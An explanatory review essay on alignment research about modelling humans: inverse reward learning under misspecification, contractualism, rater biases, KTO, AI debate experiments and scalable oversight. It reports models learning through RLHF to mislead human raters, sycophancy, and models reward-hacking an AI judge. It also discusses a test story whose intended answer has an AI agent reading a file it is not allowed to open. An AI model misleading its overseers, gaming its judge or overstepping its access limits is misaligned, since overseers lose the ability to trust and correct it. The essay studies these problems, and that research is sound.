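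The second result excludes such cases. It assumes that the probability of each action depends on the person's values in a well-behaved way (strong log-concavity). Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead that person to prefer vanilla. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the person's true values and θ the machine's estimate of them. Then, on average over the data the machine might observe,

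‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here *D* is the average divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts such a person would act, and *c* is a positive constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the expected squared error. But the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem, and a designer who relied on the bound without checking the assumption might be confident and badly wrong.

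Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in which they gave artificial agents biases of various sizes. Some agents were short-sighted, and others had false beliefs about how the world would respond to their actions. Smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the human model more like the real players, the machine's estimate of the goal improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the machine only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad, and human values are more complex than that.

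A better human model can also reduce the error without changing what the machine does. In the cake example, if the designer assumes a present bias of 1 unit when the true bias is 2, the machine infers that cake is worth 0.39 units more than fruit. That is closer to the truth than 1.39, but the machine still buys cake. It buys fruit only if the assumed bias is above 1.39.

Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well even when the human model is correct. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside, but suggest that later work should consider it together with errors in the human model, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have also studied these errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning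 to Misspecification* (2024).

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, random noise and the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over chance events. They used simulations because nobody can assign a bias to a volunteer or know a volunteer's true reward function, which is needed to check the machine's inferences. In small random environments, seven of the eight departures could make those inferences more accurate than perfect rationality did, provided that the departure was of the right strength, the machine knew about it and there was enough data.

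A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about what that person wants than a rational person's behaviour does. A perfectly rational man would eat cake every night whether he liked it slightly more than fruit or far more. If he sometimes takes fruit instead, a machine can estimate the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information, where 1.39 would identify the preferences exactly). A driver who planned less than half as far ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, and the machine gained 0.696 units.

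The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the machine treat systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had observed nothing and kept its initial guess. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' result on small errors, since ignoring a strong bias is a large error. In many cases, it was enough for the machine to have the right type of bias and roughly the right strength. If that is also true of real people, psychologists could help a great deal just by establishing which biases operate in which situations, which is easier than measuring each bias in each person.

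More recent work considers people who are still learning what to do. A beginner at chess makes bad moves without wanting to lose, and improves with practice, so a fixed model of human behaviour doesn't fit. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a machine that observes such a learner and tries to infer the reward they are pursuing. In one version, the learner's average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero over time. In the other, the learner approaches the best Boltzmann-rational policy. For each version, they prove either that some inference methods have guarantees or that guarantees are impossible. Both versions assume that the learner eventually does well, which is reasonable for chess but less so for someone who has given in to the same temptation for twenty years.

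### Preferences as the target

All of these researchers try to find the preferences behind people's choices, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue is the wrong target. They criticise four views that they group together as *preferentism*: people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent; being rational means maximising expected utility; an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences; and it is aligned with many people if it satisfies their preferences added together in some way. Choice experiments bear directly on the first view, while the other three are mainly about what people and machines ought to do.

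Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first, arguing that a single number for each outcome leaves out too much. Someone deciding between a better job abroad and living near an ailing parent may have no settled ranking of the two, and a utility function imposes one. They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to choose. A machine that records only the choice doesn't learn the reasons for it, so it can't predict what the person would choose if those reasons changed. When preferences change or differ between contexts, it is unclear which of them the machine should satisfy.

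We would expect framing and context effects if people constructed their preferences on the spot, but also if they had stable preferences and expressed them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that choices alone won't settle which explanation is right, because the same behaviour can be divided into values and errors in very different ways. The experiments therefore count strongly against Boltzmann rationality but only weakly against the existence of stable preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a decisive argument for any of their theses.

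They propose instead that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should act as a good assistant would, which may involve refusing some of what its user wants. The people a system affects should negotiate those standards. This raises the question of what a machine should do in a case nobody has negotiated.

### Resource-rational contractualism

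Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, draw on a theory from moral psychology. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiations are slow and often impossible, so according to the theory, people approximate them, putting in more effort when more is at stake. The easiest approximation is to follow a rule that worked in the past. A more demanding one is *universalization*, imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way. The most demanding, short of actual negotiation, is *virtual bargaining*, imagining what the people affected would say if you could ask them.

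The experiments on virtual bargaining used stories in which a wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached, and the stranger needs an answer that day. In one story, Hank would replace a flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one for $1 million. In another, he would pour concrete down the neighbour's drains for ten cents. Someone who only applied the rule against interfering with other people's property would judge both unacceptable. Someone who imagined asking the neighbour might accept the first, because Hank could share the money and the neighbour would probably be delighted. Varying the payment and the damage can therefore show which way people are thinking. Levine and colleagues conclude from this line of research that people use a range of such approximations.

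They express the ideal agreement with a formula from the economist John Nash. For each arrangement *x*, work out how much each person *i* gains compared with not cooperating, Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*), and multiply the gains together. If two people gain 5 units each, the product is 25. If one gains 8 and the other 2, it is 16, although the total is the same, and if either gains nothing it is 0. The formula makes sense only for arrangements that leave nobody worse off, since two losses multiplied together would also give a positive number. An AI system with limited resources would choose whichever method of reasoning *m* maximises

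E[Δ*u*₁(*xₘ*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*xₘ*) − *C*(*m*, *xₘ*)],

where *xₘ* is the arrangement that the method leads to and *C* is the cost of using the method. The cost term creates a difficulty. Without it, the units in which we measure each person's gains make no difference to which arrangement is best. With it, doubling one person's units doubles the product but leaves the cost alone, so an arbitrary choice of units could decide whether the machine stops to think.

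Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Their main set contained 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In the easy half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit, while in the hard half, breaking it would do little harm and everyone would gain. They told the models to answer directly, to apply rules, to simulate a bargain, or to decide first whether the case called for rules or bargaining. All four approaches were nearly perfect on the easy stories. On the hard ones, applying rules did badly and bargaining did almost perfectly, but bargaining produced the most text on both kinds. Letting the model decide first was a compromise between accuracy and length.

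This shows that a prompt can make language models reason in these different ways, but it is weak evidence that they reason well. The researchers set the correct answers themselves by asking which action would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt instructed the models to look for that action. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard story and to obey it in every easy one. No independent group of people judged whether breaking the rule was acceptable.

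Some of the correct answers are also worrying. In one hard story, an AI research assistant finds that a misconfigured folder lets it read a colleague's file it isn't supposed to open. The file contains a figure needed for a $1 million grant application, and the colleague is unreachable. The intended answer is to read the file. A person who imagines the colleague's consent can be wrong about it, and so can a machine, which may also have a strong reason to finish the task. The prompt makes this risk worse by telling the model to assume that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent. That may be reasonable for Hank, but when a company runs thousands of copies of one model, a decision in one case is effectively a policy for all similar cases. Universalization would be the safer method here, but the experiment didn't test it.

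The theory is more convincing as an account of how machines should interpret human rules. An "emergency vehicles only" sign probably doesn't forbid a doctor from driving through in her own car to reach a patient, but it probably does forbid an ambulance driver from using the lane to visit a friend. If people understand rules as rough summaries of what everyone would agree to, a machine that did the same would make fewer literal-minded mistakes. This benefit depends on whether people do understand rules this way, which further experiments on human moral judgement could confirm or undermine.

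Defenders of preference-based methods can reply that both alternatives also depend on preferences. Nash's formula requires a measure of how much each person gains, and if a machine infers this from people's choices using a bad human model, it will work out the wrong agreement, such as offering our man cake in return for his cooperation. People who negotiate standards for an AI assistant also have to say what they want from it, and framing can affect their answers. Most of the experimental findings count against a crude human model, which defenders can replace, as Evans and colleagues did. Irving and Askell already aim at preferences corrected by reflection, so they expect people's raw choices to be inconsistent.

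This is a good reply to the claim that choice experiments have refuted preference learning. It works less well where people's considered preferences conflict, or where someone would still prefer to harm a neighbour after reflection. A better human model would help the machine infer what each person wants, but not decide whose wishes should prevail. Contractualism at least offers an answer, which is to look for terms that everyone has reason to accept. Levine and colleagues note that their framework could use a standard other than satisfied preferences, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A machine would then need to learn what people regard as a reasonable objection, and asking them may be more informative than watching them choose.

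## Experiments on people who rate and judge AI outputs

People who rate an AI system's answers judge how good the answers are so that developers can train the system on their ratings, whereas people in choice experiments mostly decide what they want for themselves. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that researchers can study how well people judge answers before the AI in question exists. In 2019, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, and tests with machines were limited to simple games. Irving and Askell therefore proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. Designers of computer interfaces do something similar in the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person produces the computer's responses, although the people in these debates would not be hidden. Irving and Askell expected the lessons about human judges to stay useful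 even as training methods change, because they expected people to stay the same.

A useful experiment has to meet several conditions that are hard to meet together. The experimenters must know the right answer to score the judge, but the judge must not know it, and at least one wrong answer must be plausible. The judge also needs some way to check what the debaters say. If only the debaters saw a coin land, no argument can show the judge whether it was heads. It is safer for judges to read a finished transcript, because a human liar's voice or hesitation might reveal the lie, and an AI system's would not. Most important, the liars have to be good at lying, because training would lead an AI debater to use whatever strategy wins. An honest person's victory over a clumsy liar is therefore weak evidence that honesty is the winning strategy, and experimenters can never be sure that no better lie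 was possible.

Irving and Askell had tried this informally. In one game, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Both could draw rectangles on it and make claims about what was inside them, and at the end each could reveal one pixel, the only move that could not be a lie. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This exposes human liars, who struggle to invent details that fast, but it might not expose a machine. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate on a different question, judges could ask questions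 throughout, and all of them identified the honest side.

Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It would help judges who can follow and check an argument to reach answers they could not have found alone, but it would lead those who accept any evidence for what they want to believe further from the truth. If so, debate works above some threshold of ability and backfires below it, and only experiments can show which side of the threshold people are on. Irving and Askell hope that selection and training could produce "superjudges", much as Philip Tetlock's forecasting project found amateurs who outperformed many professionals. They would also trust a failed experiment more than a successful one, since judges whom today's liars can fool are unlikely to do better against more capable ones.

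### What comparisons can record

Raters in RLHF usually have a simpler task than judging a debate, since they only pick the better of two answers. Developers commonly turn these picks into a reward with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a score *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*s*(A) − *s*(B)])).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1, so it also assumes that people's mistakes are random. In return, it requires far fewer comparisons. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, the model predicts that A leads C by 0.8 and should win 69% of the time, without anyone comparing the two.

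Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so A would have to lead B by 0.41, B lead C by 0.41, and C lead A by 0.41, which is impossible. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses scores for which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 times against B and 40 times against C, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. B and C also win 100 out of 200. The three fitted scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair instead of the observed 60%.

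Raters can produce such a cycle without being confused. If a third of them rank the answers ABC from best to worst, a third BCA and a third CAB, each person is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. One person can also produce a cycle by judging one pair on accuracy, the next on clarity and the last on tone.

The loss is harmless if people like the three answers about equally, but worse if equal scores conceal a disagreement. Suppose half the raters want a medical assistant to give a blunt prognosis, and the other half find that cruel and prefer a gentle one. The two answers get equal scores, so training on the scores does not reward a system for finding out which kind of patient it is talking to. Developers could detect cycles by collecting all three comparisons and represent disagreements by fitting separate scores for different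 groups of raters. Neither method helps with a bias that most raters share.

### What raters reward

One bias that can affect raters is a preference for answers that agree with their own opinions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied existing human comparisons between pairs of answers. They used a language model to label how the answers differed, for example in truthfulness, style and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and then checked which differences predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors. This is only a correlation, and agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user's beliefs are correct. They also tested answers about common misconceptions, where agreeing with the user meant saying something false. Both people and reward models trained on human judgements sometimes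 preferred a well-written false answer to a correct one.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared their marks with more careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive, and their overall preferences gave factual accuracy less weight than one would hope. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would follow if raters reward assertiveness.

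Collecting more ratings would not correct raters' bias toward assertive answers. If being correct adds 1 unit to an answer's appeal and an assertive tone adds 1.5, a confident wrong answer leads a hesitant correct one by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then choose the wrong answer 62% of the time, and a million comparisons would only measure that percentage more precisely.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with ordinary RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing computer programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3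 for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive anyone, but they learned, for instance, to support wrong answers with more convincing arguments.

The time limit makes these results look worse than they would for a patient expert. It is also fairly realistic, because companies need huge numbers of ratings and pay for raters' time. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, asks whether slower, better ratings are worth having fewer of them. It also asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss a case before they decide, or give them AI helpers, which people may either ignore or follow uncritically. The agenda frames all of these as problems of mechanism design, in which the designer takes the raters' flaws as given and looks for a procedure whose output is better than the individual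 judgements that go into it.

### KTO and prospect theory

In *KTO*, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) built a theory of human choice into the training method itself. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their *prospect theory* describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, they care less about each additional dollar, and they dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. With the typical values Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the subjective value of gaining *z* dollars is *z*^0.88 and that of losing *z* dollars is −2.25 × *z*^0.88, so a $100 loss feels 2.25 times as strong as a $100 gain.

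KTO learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, with no need for pairs. For each answer, let *r* be the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and let *z*₀ be a reference point, roughly the average of *r* over the model's own outputs. Write σ for the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry model, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). Training then tries to maximise

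*w*₊ × σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)) for a good answer, and

*w*₋ × σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*)) for a bad one,

where *w*₊ and *w*₋ are weights and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried the method on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on pairs and relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

This is good evidence that KTO is a useful training method, but very little evidence for prospect theory. By default, the formula leaves out loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature, because both weights are 1 and pushing a bad answer down counts as much as pushing a good answer up. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the original power curve with σ because it is easier to optimise. More importantly, the gains and losses in prospect theory belong to the person who is choosing, whereas *r*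 is a change in a model's log-probabilities, which no rater sees or cares about.

The method's success also has an engineering explanation. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer that the model already treats as very good or very bad has little effect on training. This protects the model from wrong labels, whatever the raters' psychology. To test the psychological explanation, an experimenter could measure individual raters' loss aversion with gambles, train one model with weights that match those measurements and another with weights that don't, and see which model's answers the raters prefer.

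### Debate as an answer to weak judges

All of these methods depend on raters recognising a good answer. Debate aims to relax that requirement. Only one debater can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and Askell give the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this without knowing anything about Bali. The Alaska debater would presumably have used a better objection if it had one, so even a short exchange is evidence that the unused arguments were weaker.

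In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI carried out the plan to test this with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading the debate. They first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers, but even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters were unreliable.

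The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They also often controlled how the judge framed the problem, so that a series of individually true claims led to the wrong answer. The researchers responded by making debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and settle the debate on that. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, claiming to have meant whatever was convenient. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and quote any inconsistency to the judge. The copy did not know what the opponent had said since. Because people can't be copied, the experimenters could only approximate this, for example by using teams of two.

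Cross-examination seemed to help, but a dishonest debater could still produce an argument so large that the honest side could not find the flaw it knew was there. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if nobody could point out a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues were looking for ways to break debate, so their work gives no overall success rate, but it does show that the honest side has no automatic advantage in practice.

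### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The first larger experiments used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one and to pick supporting passages. The writers earned a bonus whenever they convinced a judge. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to search a story of about 5,000 words and choose between the two answers. They saw the story alone, with the selected passages, or with both the passages and the arguments.

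Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and passages. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey mistrusted the arguments, but these judges were as accurate as the others. The writers had argued independently of each other, so the researchers suspected that rebuttals would help. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without any arguments.

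*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions and obtained the opposite result. The judges saw only the excerpts of the story that the debaters chose. The debaters were people, many from a university debating team. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When the researchers compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones, they found that greater skill made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, as a supporter of debate would hope.

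In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models that could read the story. The models wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or any help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

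Both experiments give judges quotations from a text they cannot see, and these alone must account for some of the 28-point gain that Khan and colleagues report. Consultancy is a better comparison because a consultant can quote too, but the judge hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used an AI judge to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of debate. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing a consultant for each answer, and 65.7% after a debate. Hearing both sides without a debate therefore gave more than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant.

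### Judges who start with an opinion

In real oversight, the judge is seldom neutral, because an engineer checking the work of a highly capable system will usually expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reproduced this situation with 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with a language model, and they knew it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had picked questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three out of four.

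The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after chatting with the model. Someone who always copied the model's answer would have scored 75%. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. They scored 73% after the chat, compared with 69% for the rest, but the overall benefit was not statistically significant. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model's replies during the chat supported the correct answer. In 40, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

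People can evidently detect some errors this way, but not enough to make up for the times they overrule a model that is right. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's answers online, and the participants became more confident in those answers even when they were false. The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone, and concluded that the people probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. Human supervisors will have less and less such knowledge to contribute as models improve.

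Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose some judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and others who were sceptical of it. They collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, though debate helped those who accepted the consensus more. When a consultant argued against their initial belief, the accuracy of judges who accepted the consensus fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

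*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on prior beliefs. Across five conditions, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each judge saw only one debate, so judges could not learn from earlier ones. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

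The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The judges also started below guessing, at 41.3%, because many of them held beliefs that pointed to the wrong answer. A debate that only confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing would not have improved its accuracy. Carro and colleagues' results for groups are harder to explain by guessing. When they combined several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

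This supports one idea in the UK AISI agenda, since judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, though they made up only 27.6% of the total. Discussing the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who did so were right 63.0% of the time just before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

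### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What judges could read | Compared with | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | The whole story, for 90 seconds | The same without arguments | No clear improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | Excerpts chosen by the debaters | Consultancy (74%) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations chosen by the debaters | Answering without help (60%) | 88% |
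| Carro and colleagues | The debate | The same judges beforehand (41.3%) | 57.6% |

The gains are largest where the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, because the debate then both supplies evidence and tests it. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the story themselves, and once someone had pointed them to the right passages, arguments about those passages added nothing. To explain why their AI judges' results differed from those of Khan and colleagues' judges, Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate may help most when it provides missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already has.

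The choice of baseline also matters. It is easy to beat a person who has no information, and only a little harder to beat one who trusts a consultant who is wrong half the time, because that person will be right half the time. Recchia and colleagues set a harder baseline, simply believing the model, and people who had read both sides did not beat it. A company whose model is right 95% of the time would need judges who can find the wrong 5% of answers without rejecting too many good ones. An experiment in which the expert is wrong half the time provides little evidence about whether judges can do this.

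Differences between judges probably explain some of the variation, but none of these experiments randomly assigned judges to receive training. The indirect evidence is mixed. Parrish and colleagues' workers received feedback after every question and improved by about 4 percentage points between their first and last ten tasks. Recchia and colleagues gave all their participants advice on how to question the model, and telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues' best judges were able and had plenty of time but were still unreliable, so the researchers worked on the rules of the debate instead. Irving and Askell's hope for "superjudges" is still reasonable, but hardly anyone has tested it.

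### Judges much weaker than the AI

The high accuracy on hidden stories probably overstates how well debate would work when an AI system is far more capable than its judge, which is the situation the proposal is meant for. Judges who haven't read a story can still understand a sentence quoted from it, so one quotation may settle the question. A textbook quotation is much less useful to a judge who doesn't understand quantum mechanics, because missing understanding is harder to supply than missing information. Barnes and colleagues used physics problems that required this kind of understanding, and their judges had much more trouble.

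Experiments with AI judges can more easily vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that debates without hidden information offered little benefit over asking the judge directly, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the gap is moderate. Carro and colleagues' own AI judges fit this pattern loosely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Their human judges fit the pattern less well, because debate helped them even though the gap between a layperson and Claude Opus 4.5 on technical subjects is presumably large. Carro and colleagues treat this interpretation as tentative because they did not vary the gap on purpose and people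 differ from small language models in many other ways.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play several oversight games against each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the results: debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on an AI judge's verdicts. With an ordinary reward, the models learned to exploit the judge and their accuracy eventually collapsed. With debate, each model had an opponent that could point out attempts to exploit the judge, and accuracy held up through many steps of training, although it levelled off below what training on the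 correct answers achieved. This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge from a system trained to win its approval. But the judge was an AI and the answers were checkable. The researchers say it is still unclear whether the benefit extends to tasks where nobody can check the answers.

Human judges have not yet faced debaters trained to exploit their weaknesses. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for positions the experimenters assigned, so the results describe average debates, not the worst that a system trained to exploit the judge could produce. In a theoretical paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. A jury whose members share a bias would not reduce it, because a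 majority vote only cancels errors that differ from person to person.

The over-large arguments that Barnes and colleagues could not find a way to handle are also a problem of weak judges, though here the honest debater cannot handle them either. In 2025, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposed new rules to deal with such arguments, at least in theory. UK AISI notes that nobody had tested these rules empirically and suggests having people play both parts, as Irving and Askell recommended in 2019. It also points out that recent human experiments have dropped cross-examination, the one remedy that had seemed to help against ambiguity, and calls for someone to replicate its benefit.

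Even a successful replication would need questions with known answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging whether a safety assessment has overlooked something important is one such task. Experimenters could approximate these tasks with questions that were open when the judges answered them and have since been settled, such as whether a scientific finding would replicate. They could then recruit judges ranging from laypeople to specialists, keep the same debaters, and measure how quickly accuracy falls as the gap in expertise between judges and debaters widens.

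## Brain recordings and cell maps

Experiments on raters and judges treat people as a source of answers, but a designer who wants a machine to care about people the way people care about each other needs to know what in the brain produces that caring. Steven Byrnes has proposed a detailed theory of what does, and neuroscientists have recorded from enough kinds of brain cells in enough species to check parts of it.

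### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts *learn from scratch*. At first, such a part is no more useful to the animal than chance, and it improves only by learning during the animal's life. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026, he compares it to a neural network with random initial weights, or to a blank flash drive. He includes the cortex (defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus), the striatum and the cerebellum in this category. Together they make up about 90% of the human brain by volume, and he calls them the *learning subsystem*. The hypothalamus and brainstem, with a few small neighbours, form the *steering subsystem*. They work from birth, following rules that the genome specifies, and supply the drives, reflexes and rewards.

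Byrnes thinks the genome can specify the cortex's learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its regions and how fast each region learns, so his view differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. The steering subsystem can also change somewhat. For example, when a mouse wins fights, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens and makes it more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, because it stores something like a single number, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

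Many researchers disagree about the cortex. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution built specialised modules into it, and others who think evolution "pretrained" it, as engineers pretrain a neural network before giving it a new task. If either group is right, some human values might come from innate machinery in the cortex, and a map of the hypothalamus would miss them.

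### Reward prediction errors

Rewards can shape behaviour only if the learning subsystem has some way of using them. The best-known candidate relies on the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A standard method in reinforcement learning, temporal-difference learning, defines it as

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the value the learner assigned to its previous situation, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of its current one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards.

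Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means an 80% chance of juice worth 1 unit, with no other reward to follow. The light then has a value of 0.8, and the situation after the juice is due has a value of 0. If the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The monkey adjusts its estimate by a fraction of the error, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the light's value rises to 0.82 or falls to 0.72. The error is 0.2 on about 80% of trials and −0.8 on the other 20%, so over many trials the changes cancel out and the estimate stays near 0.8. If the light comes on without warning, it produces an error of 0.8 (taking γ as 1), because the monkey now expects juice, even though none has arrived.

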